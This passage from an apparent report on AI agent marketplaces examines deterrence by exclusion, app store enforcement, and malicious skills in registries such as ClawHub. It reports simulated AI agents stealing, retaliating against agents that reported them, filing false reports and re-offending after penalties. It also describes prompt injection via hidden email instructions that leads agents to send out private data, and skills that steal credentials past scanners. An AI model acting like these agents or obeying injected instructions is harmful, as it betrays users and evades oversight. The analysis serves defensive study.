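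An entry fee has a similar drawback. To deter a $5,000 breach that enforcers catch half the time, a market would have to charge $10,000 for each new name. That would hardly affect a large company but might keep a freelance programmer out. Friedman and Resnick point out that a fee can exclude poorer members and still be too low to deter the richest. They suggest giving each person a single permanent pseudonym per community, which an intermediary could certify without learning which pseudonym belongs to whom. That would also stop one person from posing as many (a Sybil attack), if the intermediary could tell real applicants apart.

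A good reputation can add to the temptation to cheat. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models a market in which AI agents with better and longer records handle more business. This gives an agent's owner more to lose from misconduct, but also more to steal. Suppose the programmer's $1,000 is a 5% commission on $20,000 of orders, and he could disappear with one month's orders. If he can't get around a ban, the threat of one is just enough to stop him, because $20,000 is below the $24,500 limit. If his business doubles, both figures double, so the ban still deters him. But if he can return under a new name, which still costs $200, growth only makes the theft more attractive.

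Gatta and colleagues consider a stake, a deposit that the owner forfeits for misconduct. If the programmer could return for $200 and enforcers caught half of all thefts, deterring him from stealing $20,000 would take a stake of $39,800, more than three years of his income. Honest owners would have to lock up the same amount, and in the model this can lead them to put less effort into their service. Somebody must also have the authority to decide when an owner forfeits the stake, and an open marketplace may not have such a body.

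Rival markets weaken the threat even when names are permanent. According to Milgrom and colleagues, fairs that competed with Champagne attracted merchants who came to cheat once and then went back to Champagne, where they were still in good standing. The strength of the threat depends on how much a service earns in the market that would exclude it. If the programmer makes only $50 a month through a small registry, its threat to remove him deters breaches worth up to $1,225. The small registry could deter much larger breaches if larger registries copied its removals. Milgrom and colleagues admit that their model does not explain how news of a cheat travelled from one market to another. Today that news can travel instantly, but other operators may ignore it.

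### Who pays for the punishment

The condition assumes that others will carry out the exclusion, but this may cost them money. A company that drops the programmer's service has to find a replacement, and its refusal takes away only a small part of his income, so it would be better off leaving the punishment to other customers. If customers who bring in 60% of his income stay, exclusion costs him $19,600 instead of $49,000, and the limit falls to $9,800. The Maghribi merchants would have faced the same problem, since it was costly to replace an experienced agent who had cheated somebody else.

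One way to get participants to shun a cheat is to shun anyone who keeps dealing with it. This only works if others can see who is dealing with whom, and an open marketplace usually hides that. Exclusion is easier when a gatekeeper can remove a service by a single decision, but a marketplace that takes a commission loses income whenever it does so, and it loses the most by removing its busiest services.

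Reporting a breach also takes effort, and a victim may get nothing for it. *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) describes two designs for simulated markets. In one, an agent can spend 1 unit to inflict 3 units of damage on another, which leaves the punisher worse off. In the other, a victim pays 1 unit to file a complaint and receives 3 if it succeeds, while the offender pays 5. An invalid complaint costs the victim a further 2. If a complaint that fails for lack of proof counts as invalid, a victim should file only when the chance of winning is at least 60%. Heavy fines for false complaints may therefore discourage many victims from reporting real breaches.

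Victims may also fear retaliation. Wolitzky cites evidence that eBay sellers answered bad ratings with bad ratings of their own, and in 2008 eBay stopped sellers from rating buyers negatively. AI agents can retaliate as well. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) describes a simulated town of ten agents that could steal from, threaten or hit one another and report such crimes. In the study where agents could file reports from anywhere, 32 of the 272 crimes were against agents that had reported a crime.

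The judge may be dishonest too. Milgrom and colleagues consider one who threatens to invent an unpaid judgment unless a trader bribes him. In their model, he would lose fees by doing this, because traders refuse the bribe and stop using him. Hyland-Wood and colleagues ran a version of their town in which one organisation hosted the platform and cheated. It upheld all 55 of its own false reports and none of the 42 complaints against its agents. The other two organisations' agents kept filing complaints with the host, 3 on the first day and 24 on the second, and never proposed removing any of its agents, although they could have. In a real market, the people who run the agents would have to notice the cheating and leave.

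### Makers who have nothing to lose

Some makers have no profit to lose. Many tools in public registries are free, so π is zero, at least in money. A hobbyist might still care about her reputation. But someone who publishes a tool only to steal passwords has no honest business to protect, and raising p won't deter him while L is zero. An intelligence service that wants a company's secrets may be willing to lose money on a tool for years. Excluding makers like these can limit the damage after someone detects the breach, but the threat of exclusion doesn't deter them. The market has to make the breach impossible or find another penalty that affects them.

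### Whether the condition describes the agent or its owner

The threat of exclusion can deter someone who receives the income, expects to be around next month, and can choose not to commit the breach. The programmer fits this description, but an AI agent usually doesn't, because it keeps none of the money and may not remember an earlier penalty.

Hyland-Wood and colleagues ran the most direct test of deterrence. When an agent in their town proved a crime, the simulation penalised the offender at once. After 49 of the 57 penalties, the offender committed another crime, typically within an hour of simulated time. Seven of the other eight penalties came in the last two hours, when little time remained to offend again.

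This result is less general than it looks. One agent received 54 of the 57 penalties, and its instructions told it to "manufacture productive conflict". In its reasoning, it treated a report as more conflict, so the penalty gave it little reason to stop. All the agents ran on Grok, which the researchers chose as a worst case. Their earlier study weakly suggests that enforcement did deter other agents. Across five runs, agents other than the main offender committed 39 crimes without enforcement, 18 when proof was uncertain, and 9 when a signed record made it certain. But results varied widely between runs, and few victims reported anything.

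An owner can also instruct an agent to act as if the condition applied to it. Keppo and colleagues in effect chose δ when they prompted their pricing agents to be patient or short-sighted. An agent told to protect long-run income and given information about past penalties might well avoid a breach that would get it banned. But this deterrence still depends on the owner's calculation, and it fails if the agent does not follow the instructions.

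*Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes rules for a knowledge base that agents maintain together. Its penalties are partly meant to alert operators that they should step in. For agents that have no memory or whose operators don't respond, it relies on containment, such as limiting how fast an agent can act. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) describes a milder form of exclusion, in which a platform moves a suspect agent to a restricted pool with few counterparties and closer scrutiny. This also limits the harm the agent can do, whether or not anyone learns from the penalty.

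An owner is harder to deter from a breach he never intended. He can't decide against it, but he can pay for testing and supervision that make it less likely. Suppose testing costs $500 a month and cuts the monthly chance of a breach that leads to exclusion from 2% to 0.5%. If exclusion costs him $49,000, testing reduces his expected loss by about $735 a month, which is more than he pays for it. If he can return under a new name for $200, testing reduces his expected loss by only $3 a month and isn't worth the money.

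## App stores: review before listing and removal after

Apple and Google have more power to exclude than anyone in an open marketplace of AI services. Each decides which apps to list in the store that most of its phone users rely on. Each also makes the phone's operating system, so it can disable apps already installed. Their record is a rough guide to the most that a gatekeeper can achieve.

### From registration to remote disabling

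Suppose the freelance programmer turns his comparison service into a phone app. The store's operator can stop him at several points:

1. He registers as a developer. Apple refused more than 138,000 enrolments in 2025, according to Apple's *The App Store stopped over $2.2 billion in potentially fraudulent transactions* (2026).
2. He submits the app for review. Software looks for malicious patterns, and human reviewers check the app against the store's guidelines. Google runs more than 10,000 safety checks on every app it publishes.
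3. The store lists the app. New versions go through review too, and Apple turned down nearly 800,000 updates in 2025.
4. Users, journalists or officials complain about the app, or the operator finds a problem when it rechecks.
5. The operator removes the app from the catalogue. The programmer can appeal.
6. For fraud or repeated violations, the operator closes his developer account.
7. The operator disables copies that people have already installed. The Chrome browser, for example, switches off extensions that Google has labelled as malware.

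An operator can remove an app from its store without disabling copies already installed. The Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, tested "nudify" apps, which use AI to turn an ordinary photo of someone into a fake nude. Apple and Google removed some of them from their stores, but the removed apps still worked on the test phones, according to the group's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify Apps* (2026).

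### What the yearly totals leave out

Apple and Google both publish yearly totals. The 2025 figures below come from Apple's *2025 App Store Transparency Report* and from Google (2026). The 2024 figures come from AppleInsider's *Millions of apps were denied by Apple in 2024 amid fraud crackdown* and heise online's *Google: AI systems blocked 1.75 million malicious apps in 2025*.

| | Apple's App Store | Google Play |
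|---|---|---|
| Rejected or blocked, 2025 | 2.09 million of 9.1 million submissions | 1.75 million apps |
| Rejected or blocked, 2024 | 1.93 million of 7.7 million submissions | 2.36 million apps |
| Developer accounts closed, 2025 | 193,035 | more than 80,000 |

The two companies count differently. Apple counts submissions, and a developer may submit the same app several times. In 2025 it approved 387,087 submissions that it had previously rejected. It cited its performance rules about nine times as often as its safety rules, so many of the rejected apps were probably faulty rather than dangerous.

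These totals don't show how many bad apps got through. A store that blocked two million could have missed twenty thousand or another two million. Google's total fell by about a quarter in a year and Apple's rose by 8%, and both companies present the change as a success. Google credits measures that discourage bad developers from trying, but its total would also fall if reviewers had started to miss more bad apps.

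Apple also removed 166,899 apps that it had already listed, twice as many as in 2024. It removed 90,608 for fraud and 72,271 because they were outdated, but only 360 for sexual or pornographic content. Developers appealed against 26,305 removals, and Apple restored 423 apps. Apple says most of the appeals concerned illegal or fraudulent apps, which may well be right, but it was judging its own decisions.

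### Four years of the Chrome Web Store

Moreno, Vallina-Rodriguez and Tapiador (2024), in *Did I Vet You Before?*, examined what gets through review in the Chrome Web Store, Google's store for extensions (small programs that add features to a browser). They checked the store daily from March 2020 to March 2024 and collected 366,617 extensions. They also collected the labels Google attaches to extensions that leave the store, which indicate whether Google or the developer withdrew each one, and why.

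The researchers then looked for extensions that behaved like ones Google had removed. Their software recorded which browser functions each extension used, by reading its code and by running it in isolation. A language model turned each record into a list of numbers, so that similar extensions got similar numbers, and a clustering program grouped the close matches. If Google had removed at least one extension in a group, the researchers treated the others as likely violators.

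This produced 6,444 groups containing about 101,000 extensions. Google had removed 72% of them and developers had withdrawn another 11%. The remaining 17%, or 17,021 extensions, were still listed.

That number is an estimate. In a test on 220 pairs of extensions, the researchers' method correctly judged whether the two were alike 83% of the time. An extension that resembles a violator may also be legitimate, since criminals sometimes copy the code of legitimate extensions. The method also can't find a violator unlike anything Google has removed. The researchers confirmed 180 violations by hand and reported them. These included 23 empty extensions that had been published from Google's own corporate accounts and that soon disappeared from the store.

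Of the 101,000 extensions, 86% came out after the earliest one in their group that Google removed. Google could have caught many of them by comparing each new submission with its own past removals. Moreno and colleagues conclude that Google had no rule for making this comparison.

The median violating extension stayed in the store for 581 days, adjusted for those still listed when the study ended. Of the extensions Google removed, it removed only 13% within a month. A maker would therefore typically have about 19 months to profit from a breach, which considerably weakens the threat of exclusion.

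The median was 282 days for malware, 443 for what Google calls minor policy violations and 743 for other policy violations. It makes sense for Google to prioritise malware, but the labels behind this comparison are unreliable. In one group of about 2,550 nearly identical extensions, Google labelled roughly a third as malware, a third as minor policy violations and a third as other policy violations.

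Most violators had very few users, and half of those still listed had 17 or fewer. But one group attracted more than 150 million users in about two months, so a store could greatly improve its median removal time and still be too slow in the cases that matter most.

Google also did not always enforce its rule that repeated violations lead to suspension. There were still likely violators in the store from 663 publishers who had already had several extensions removed. These publishers accounted for 1,896 of the 17,021 likely violators, or 11%.

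Enforcement worked best on a norm that was easy to check. In June 2021 Google banned sets of near-identical extensions and gave wallpaper extensions as an example. Wallpaper extensions, which replace the page that opens in a new tab, made up 83% of the extensions in the largest groups. Nearly all of those were gone by the end of the study. Moreno and colleagues suspect this was because the extensions were easy to find by words in their names, such as "wallpaper" and "new tab".

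Later measurements cover narrower categories. Early in 2026, the Tech Transparency Project found 55 nudify apps in Google Play and 47 in the App Store, according to Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps*. According to Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises*, Google then removed 31 of them, and Apple said it had removed 28, though the group counted 27. In October, the group could reach 135 such apps from test accounts for a 13-year-old boy. The searches differed, so the number of apps may not have grown. Other researchers tested 155 face-swapping apps from the two stores, and 109 could make fake nudes, according to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in Apple and Google stores*.

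Searches aimed at one kind of app show that many apps that could do something both stores prohibit still passed review, and that outsiders did much of the detecting. These searches can't show what share of all prohibited apps a store's review misses. In July, San Francisco's city attorney sent Apple and Google cease-and-desist letters over 13 apps, as Tate (2026) reported in *Apple and Google ordered by San Francisco attorney to take action*. Apple then removed several nudify apps, according to Pal (2026) in *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*.

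### Why approval goes out of date

Reviewers approve an app based on how it behaves when they test it. Afterwards the app can load new content or settings from its developer's server, so an app approved as a calculator can become something else without a new submission. Apple calls this bait-and-switch and removed nearly 59,000 apps for it in 2025, equal to about a third of all its removals that year.

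In November 2026, *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) described a network of more than 400 apps and websites that posed as harmless tools. The apps revealed a deepfake generator only after installation. Apple removed 19 of them, according to *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (AppleInsider, 2026).

Apps can change without deceiving anyone. *Who's Watching You Zoom?* (Goenka, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of 14,000 Android apps in which 49% asked for more permissions in later versions. The paper's own year-long study of apps for the video-calling service Zoom found a marked rise in requests for more data than the apps needed, especially among newer apps.

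The obvious remedy is to review apps again after listing. China's industry ministry has done this since 2019 in campaigns against privacy violations. Stores must review new submissions, while officials and their contractors recheck a selection of listed apps every month or two. By June 2022 they had reviewed more than 3.22 million apps, and stores had removed at least 3,000. The number removed is small partly because companies can usually avoid removal by fixing the problem within a deadline, such as five working days.

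Jing, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Privacy Law Enforcement Under Centralized Governance*, interviewed 18 engineers who had dealt with these reviews. The engineers believed the campaigns had reduced the number of apps that invade privacy, but they worried about techniques for evading review. Rechecking limits how long a changed app can stay listed, but it doesn't help against an app that detects a test and follows the rules until it ends. The engineers also complained that different stores sent them conflicting reports on the same app, so a developer who wanted to comply could not always tell what to fix.

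Review is weaker still for a service that runs on its maker's server. An app reviewer has a copy of the program, but someone reviewing the comparison service could only send it requests and look at the answers. The programmer could also start selling places in the ranking the day after the review.

### When the norm is a judgement

People largely agree that a program that steals passwords is malware, but they agree less about whether a game suits a ten-year-old. *Detecting Content Rating Violations in Android Applications* (Denipitiyage, Silva and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis of 20,000 Google Play apps in which about 19% had inconsistent ratings from different countries' authorities.

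Google Play bases its age ratings on a questionnaire that the developer fills in. Denipitiyage and colleagues trained a model to predict a game's Australian rating from its description, icon and screenshots, then checked games whose official rating differed from the prediction. They identified 71 likely violations, about 17% of the games they checked. Nine of the 71 had Google's "Teacher Approved" badge, which is supposed to mean that teachers and other specialists have assessed the app.

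The model learned from the ratings of the 20,000 most popular games, on the assumption that those were more accurate. It can therefore detect when a game's rating differs from those of similar games, but not whether the usual rating is right. If most developers underrated violence, the model would learn to underrate it too. Checking software against a value judgement requires someone to supply correct judgements first, and developers had supplied most of the ones used here.

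Denipitiyage and colleagues expected Apple's ratings to be more accurate because Apple's staff review apps by hand. The Tech Transparency Project found that Apple also relies on developers' descriptions. The group's April 2026 investigation of both stores, *Dangerous by Design*, found 31 nudify apps rated suitable for minors. A phone set to block adult apps would not have blocked these.

### Other stores

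Exclusion from an app store is less effective if developers can reach users elsewhere. *Taking a Bite Out of the Forbidden Fruit* (Khanlari and Rahmati, 2026) examines three unofficial iPhone app stores in Iran. People there cannot open an Apple account, because of American sanctions and the way Apple applies them, so the stores serve customers who have done nothing wrong. Of the 1,767 apps it analyses, about 510 were missing from Apple's store, including many that Iranians need in daily life.

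The stores get around Apple's control by misusing features meant for testing apps or distributing them within a company. An ordinary developer account costs $99 a year and lets its owner install test apps on up to 100 iPhones. A store adds each customer's phone to one of its accounts and signs every app with that account's certificate, which the phone accepts. Apple often detects these accounts and revokes their certificates, which stops the customers' apps from working. The store then buys another account, signs the apps again and tells customers to download them again. At the list price, a new account costs about a dollar per iPhone, so revocation, Apple's strongest sanction, is mostly an inconvenience.

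Customers who leave the official store also lose the protection of its review. Khanlari and Rahmati found at least 159 cracked apps, which have had their copy protection removed, and more than 180 apps containing software libraries associated with piracy. Such altered apps may also contain malicious code.

Installing apps from outside the official store is called sideloading. Since March 2024, iPhone users in the European Union have been able to do this through other companies' app stores, under EU rules meant to open Apple's system to competitors. Apple keeps some control because it must approve those stores. In May 2026, it reported blocking 2.9 million attempts in one month to install or open apps distributed illicitly outside its own store and the approved ones.

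Android has long allowed sideloading, and Google's security software checks apps on the phone wherever they came from. In 2025 the software identified more than 27 million new malicious apps from outside Google Play. Google is also extending identity checks to developers who don't use its store, with a lighter option for students and hobbyists whose apps reach only a few devices.

A company that controls the operating system can enforce a rule against malware well beyond the apps in its own store. AI services that trade over a network don't share an operating system. The nearest equivalent is the software that runs each agent, but the maker of that software can block a service only for its own users.

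### X and Grok

In January 2026, users of the social network X got its AI chatbot, Grok, to produce sexualised images of real women and children. Apple and Google ban such material from their app stores. On 9 January, three US senators asked the two companies to remove X and Grok, at least during an investigation, and to reply in writing by 23 January, according to Digital Policy Alert's *United States senators sent letter to Apple and Google*. On 14 January, campaign groups made the same demand of Google in UltraViolet's *Coalition of 28 Digital Rights, Child Safety, and Women’s Rights Organizations* (2026).

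Both apps stayed in both stores. Apple said little in public but told the senators, in a letter that NBC News later obtained, that it had acted in private. According to 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store*, Apple found that X and Grok broke its guidelines and required a plan for better moderation. It rejected a first update of Grok because the changes didn't go far enough. It then accepted a revised version of X, rejected Grok again and warned that it could remove the app. After further changes, it decided that Grok had "substantially improved" and approved it.

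Google's response is harder to establish. iDrop News' *The Grok-Apple Standoff* reports that neither company published a reply to the senators, and the letter NBC News obtained was from Apple.

Apple says the threat worked without a ban. NBC News found that Grok produced far fewer such images by the spring than in January, but still documented dozens of new cases within a month. Apple's threat may explain only part of the decline, because X was also under heavy pressure from the public and politicians. Even if Apple had banned the app, people could still have used Grok on the web.

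A milder sanction followed in South Korea, where X's age rating on Google Play rose to 19+ in June after Grok's policy on adult content changed (Tsai, 2026, *X app age rating raised to 19+ on South Korean Google Play*). Both stores still carried Grok in December, as Sherman (2026) complained in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*.

Several findings suggest that stores do not spare popular apps. Moreno and colleagues found that the extensions Google had removed and the likely violators it had left up had similar numbers of users. The engineers whom Jing and colleagues interviewed said that Chinese stores reviewed popular apps more strictly than unpopular ones. In November 2026 Apple removed Talkie, an AI chatbot app with 11 million monthly users, after reports that its characters had sent sexual messages to children (Sorace, 2026, *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from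 App Store*). Stores do have a financial reason to spare popular apps, since they take a commission on many sales. The 135 nudify apps that the Tech Transparency Project found in October had earned $3.9 billion in total, though this includes money from their harmless features.

Apple may therefore have been lenient toward X and Grok more because of their owner's influence than because of their number of users. The senators suspected that politics mattered. Their statement, *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X* (Office of Senator Ron Wyden), contrasted the companies' inaction with how quickly they had removed apps for reporting immigration enforcement after pressure from the Department of Homeland Security. None of this proves a motive, but both stores had the power to remove Grok and a rule against what it was producing, and they chose to keep it.

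## Registries of AI tools and skills

Unlike Apple and Google, the operators of most AI skill registries have no control over the systems where people use the skills they list. Skills are also harder to review than apps, since they consist mostly of plain-language instructions.

A skill for comparing warranties might be two pages of English about which clauses matter, plus a short script that downloads the documents. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this format with earlier ways of extending an AI system. ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI offered in 2023 and 2024, ran on their makers' servers, could perform only the operations they declared, and had to pass a review before publication. MCP tools still declare their operations, but nobody has to review them first. Skills don't have to declare their operations or pass a review. The agent reads the instructions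 and can run the scripts with whatever permissions it already has.

A scanner that searches for known malicious code may miss a harmful skill. An instruction to send log files to an outside address is normal in a skill for reporting software bugs, but would probably be theft in a skill for comparing warranties. A reviewer has to judge whether each instruction fits the skill's purpose.

Reviewers also can't tell from a skill's text how much damage it could do. Li and colleagues point out that the same skill runs in an isolated environment on Anthropic's Claude API but with the user's full privileges in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, although Claude Code now offers isolation too. The warranty skill might be able to read saved passwords on one host but not on another. A user who approves a skill once also approves everything it does later. In December 2025, security researchers showed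 that a modified skill could use this approval to run ransomware.

The host can prevent some of this harm by restricting which functions a skill can use. Hossain, Puppala and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems*, ran suspect skills in an isolated environment. Nearly all the attacks they confirmed used powerful functions, such as running commands, writing files or installing more skills. Functions that only read data produced almost none. But a host that allowed only reading would also disable many honest skills. Pandey, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Maliciousness*, examined 6,309 skills and found that half showed signs of being able to run system commands.

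### The ClawHub campaign

OpenClaw is an open-source AI agent that became very popular in early 2026, and ClawHub is the public registry where its users share skills. In February 2026, a coordinated campaign put at least 1,184 malicious skills into the registry, according to Li and colleagues. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how the skills stole cryptocurrency wallets, passwords saved in browsers, and the keys that programs use to log in to online services.

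Estimates of the share of skills that are malicious differ widely. Novaknown's *Anthropic Sold Small Teams Claude Add-ons and Kept the Malware Check* (2026) gives counts by two security companies, Koi Security and Snyk. Pandey and colleagues report their own count and cite two academic counts, one by Liu, Wang and colleagues and one by Liu, Chen and colleagues.

| Who counted | Skills examined | What they counted | Share |
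|---|---|---|---|
| Koi Security | 2,857 on ClawHub | 341 malicious skills | 11.9% |
| Snyk | 3,984 | 76 confirmed malicious payloads | 1.9% |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | 31,132 | Skills with likely malicious intent | about 5% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | 98,380 collected, 4,287 suspicious ones run | 157 skills confirmed as malicious | 0.2% |
| Pandey and colleagues | 6,309 on two marketplaces | 206 malicious and 132 suspicious skills | 5.4% |

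Much of the difference comes from the standard of proof. Liu, Chen and colleagues ran only the skills that already looked suspicious and counted only those that the run confirmed, so their 0.2% is a minimum. Pandey and colleagues relied on a score from an AI model. About a third of the listings with any sign of a threat were openly offensive security tools, which a professional tester might use legitimately.

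Estimates of how many skills are malicious also depend on when a registry is audited. Koi Security audited ClawHub during the campaign, and its count of malicious skills rose from 341 to 824 in two weeks. Registries also grow so quickly that the malicious share can fall even if nobody removes any malicious skills.

After these discoveries, OpenClaw began checking every skill uploaded to ClawHub with VirusTotal, a service that combines the results of many malware scanners. According to TechInformed's *OpenClaw adds VirusTotal scanning for ClawHub skills*, the registry automatically approves skills that VirusTotal's AI analysis finds benign. It puts warnings on suspicious skills, blocks downloads of malicious ones, and rescans all active skills every day.

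Malicious skills continued to appear despite the scans. In June, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported further cases, including two programs that steal data from Macs. In July, according to Li and colleagues, a campaign of malicious skills reached more than 1.7 million installations before anyone disrupted it. The number of victims may be much lower, because one person or automated system can install a skill many times. TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever* explains that the attackers copied existing skills and added the malicious code later.

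Daily rescans can catch changes to a skill's own files but may miss changes to other software that the skill downloads. Pandey and colleagues found that 2,871 of their listings relied on outside software, and 99% of those had at least one component with no fixed version. Whoever controls that component can change what the skill does without uploading anything to the registry.

### How much the scanners catch

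*After the Party* (Xiong and Zhang, 2026) examines what ClawHub's operators could work with once the registry had grown. It compares snapshots from 20 March and 22 June 2026, between which the number of listings rose from 33,399 to 65,175.

Users left very little feedback on these skills. The typical listing had about 500 downloads, but 77.86% of listings had neither a star nor a comment. Although 99.8% named an owner, a reputation system can't deter dishonest owners if users don't report how their skills behaved.

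The researchers found text associated with sensitive powers, such as running commands or using the network, in 85% of the skills they could read. This is a loose measure, because even a web address counted as a sign of network access. Still, it suggests that a registry wouldn't save much effort by reviewing only skills that mention such powers.

ClawHub showed results from three automated scanners: a language model that reads the skill, a program that searches its files for risky patterns, and VirusTotal. They disagreed on 23,702 of the 61,990 listings that all three had judged. If one flag is enough, 24,148 of those listings (39%) would look dangerous, but only 446 (0.7%) would if all three scanners must agree.

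To find out which scanner was right, two people with experience in software security labelled a sample of 180 skills from a set of 276 without seeing the scanners' results, then discussed their disagreements. They decided that 69 of the 180 needed closer human review. The table uses their labels to estimate how each scanner did on all 276 skills.

| Scanner | Flagged, of skills that needed a closer look | Not flagged, of skills that didn't | Correct, of all its flags |
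|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 61.06% | 81.28% | 67.40% |
| Pattern search | 21.67% | 95.38% | 74.84% |
| VirusTotal | 25.11% | 84.54% | 50.74% |

The published rates imply that about 107 of the 276 skills needed a closer look, and that about 37 of those got past all three scanners. Together the scanners caught roughly 65% of the 107, only slightly more than the 61% the language model caught alone. If their errors had been independent, they would have caught about 77%.

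Blocking every flagged skill would also block many acceptable ones. Of the 122 skills in this pool that at least one scanner flagged, about 52 were acceptable. Across the whole registry, the same policy would have hidden 39% of the listings.

These rates describe an unusual pool of skills. The researchers could only use skills whose current version exactly matched an archived copy from March. This excluded every skill changed or published since then, more than half of the registry in total. New and frequently updated skills may be easier or harder to judge. The sample is also small, so the language model's 61% has an error range of about 53% to 70%.

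The labels marked a skill as needing a closer look if it raised a definite concern about privacy, money or something similar, even if its author meant no harm. VirusTotal mainly looks for malicious files, which the labels did not measure, so its 25% doesn't mean it misses three quarters of malware.

Hossain and colleagues did test scanners on confirmed malicious skills, and some missed up to 89% of the skills whose threat lay in plain-language instructions or in how several parts worked together. They compared these scanners with their own system, on cases that suit its design. Even so, both studies suggest that a clean scan is weak evidence that a skill is safe.

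ClawHub has also become harder for outsiders to check. While Xiong and Zhang were working, the public archive of its skills went offline, and the registry stopped showing the text of comments. The researchers found that 1,601 of June's listings were gone by mid-July, but couldn't tell whether ClawHub had removed them or their publishers had withdrawn them. Their figures therefore don't show whether ClawHub removes violators faster than the Chrome Web Store, where the median time to removal was 581 days.

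Scanning stops some bad skills before anyone installs them, but it does little to deter thieves, who can revise a blocked skill or publish another.

### Two marketplaces compared

If stricter entry rules work, a marketplace that has them should contain fewer bad skills. Pandey and colleagues collected listings from ClawHub and another marketplace, skillsmp. According to its documentation, skillsmp runs an automated security scan when a user installs a skill. ClawHub's documentation describes no mandatory review before publication.

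Skillsmp nevertheless had a higher share of listings with signs of malicious intent, 6.6% compared with 3.6% on ClawHub. But a scan at installation can protect a user without removing the listing, so a count of listings may miss the effect of Skillsmp's scan. The samples also differed, because one marketplace counts stars and the other counts downloads. ClawHub's rate was 6.3% when the researchers had covered 862 of its listings, and fell to 3.6% when they reached 2,362. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of which entry rules work better.

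Pandey and colleagues' more useful finding is that skills can be risky without being malicious. Of the 1,621 listings with the highest exposure, meaning how much harm they could do if something went wrong, 1,306 were judged benign. For example, a warranty skill might search a shopper's email for receipts and send them to an outside service for analysis. Even if the skill's author is honest, a stranger could send the shopper an email containing hidden instructions, and the agent might follow them and send out other information. The researchers found 628 listings that combined access to private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out.

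Users can't learn about such risks from what authors declare. A skill's author may list the tools it uses, but only 770 of 6,061 listings did so, and 59% of those lists left out something the skill could do. The share with omissions was 88% on ClawHub and 31% on skillsmp. The format also has no specific field for access to passwords, so authors can't declare it in a form that software can check. In at least one major agent, listing a tool lets the agent use it without asking permission, but leaving a tool off the list doesn't block it.

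This would be easier to fix than malice. A registry could generate its own description of what each skill can access and show it to users before they install the skill, much as phones do with app permissions. A host could then block any access the description doesn't list. Pandey and colleagues suggest these descriptions but haven't tested whether they would change what users install.

All of their figures come from a scanner that Metano Labs builds and operates, and three of the five authors are affiliated with the company. They acknowledge an interest in the scanner, which no third party has evaluated. When they scanned 89 skills again, only 84% got the same verdict. They also read in full 140 randomly chosen skills that the scanner had judged benign, and found no missed threats. That result is still statistically consistent with a miss rate of up to about 2.1%, or about 125 listings, compared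 with the 338 that the scanner flagged.

### Directories run by AI companies

AI companies run their own directories, which are closer to app stores. Anthropic's directory lists connectors, which link its Claude models to outside tools and data. According to Anthropic's *Connector verification*, a "Verified" connector has passed a review for quality and security, while a "Community" connector has passed only automated checks. The labels affect some of a connector's features and how users find it, but Anthropic says that once a user connects a Community connector, its tools get the same access as any other connector's.

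Anthropic also warns that verification "isn't a security audit." Its directory terms let it remove a listing at any time for any reason, but Anthropic says it is "not obligated to monitor" what developers list.

Customers can also upload skills and plugins from elsewhere, but Anthropic offers malware scanning for these only on Enterprise plans, according to its *Get started with skill and plugin scanning*. Since October 2026, scanning has been on by default for Enterprise customers who had not already chosen a setting. Claude reads each new upload and returns a pass, a warning or a fail. A fail blocks the skill unless an owner or another authorised person in the customer's organisation allows it.

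Even for Enterprise customers, the scan skips MCP servers, skills that were in the organisation before scanning began, and organisations with certain privacy arrangements, such as those that handle medical records under American health privacy rules. According to Anthropic's *Skills for enterprise*, it also doesn't cover skills that developers upload through the API.

Anthropic advises companies to read every file in a skill and test its scripts in isolation, whether or not they have the scanner. That is reasonable for a company with a security team. Novaknown reports that Anthropic sells its Team plan to groups of 2 to 150 people, while an Enterprise plan requires at least 20 seats. The smallest customers are therefore the least likely to have the scanner, and they are also the least able to check skills themselves. Microsoft scans every extension for its VS Code programming editor, free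 for all users. Most of Anthropic's scans take only a minute or two, so cost alone seems a weak reason to withhold them from smaller customers.

### Rules about more than malware

A marketplace with no malware can still have services that treat people badly. The freelance programmer's comparison service, for example, sells places in its ranking but steals nothing. Anthropic's directory policy forbids this under its ban on software that serves advertisements or paid product placements, but the MCP Registry's policy does not.

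The same policy also has rules that serve values such as privacy and honesty. Software may collect only the data it needs, must match its description, and may not move money for users. In fields such as finance and medicine, Anthropic also requires a connector to get the user's explicit confirmation before doing anything irreversible.

Some of these rules are much easier to check than others. A reviewer can usually tell from a tool's functions whether it transfers money. Developers must also provide a test account, so the reviewer can read the comparison service's rankings. But the reviewer can't tell from them whether a retailer paid for first place.

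One of the most useful rules forbids skills from telling Claude to fetch further instructions from an outside source. If authors obey it, Claude follows only the instructions that Anthropic reviewed. This blocks a common way for approved skills to change after review, but the rule doesn't cover tools that run on their makers' servers.

OpenAI's GPT Store provides some evidence on how well a company enforces rules like these. It lists custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users and companies set up for a particular purpose. OpenAI banned GPTs designed for romantic relationships, but *GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) found that a search for "girlfriend" returned several chatbots labelled as girlfriends. The paper also warns that people can get around a ban on particular words by using synonyms. The developers of the girlfriend chatbots hadn't hidden what they were offering, which makes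 the search results more damaging for OpenAI.

Compliance with privacy rules was also poor. *An In-Depth Investigation of Data Collection in LLM App Ecosystems* (2024) covers 119,274 custom GPTs and 4,592 "Actions", which connect a GPT to an outside service. Nearly half of the Actions collected five or more types of data, and a fifth collected more than ten. Several collected passwords, which OpenAI explicitly prohibits. Only 5.8% clearly disclosed their data collection in a privacy policy, although this figure depends on a language model's reading of the policies.

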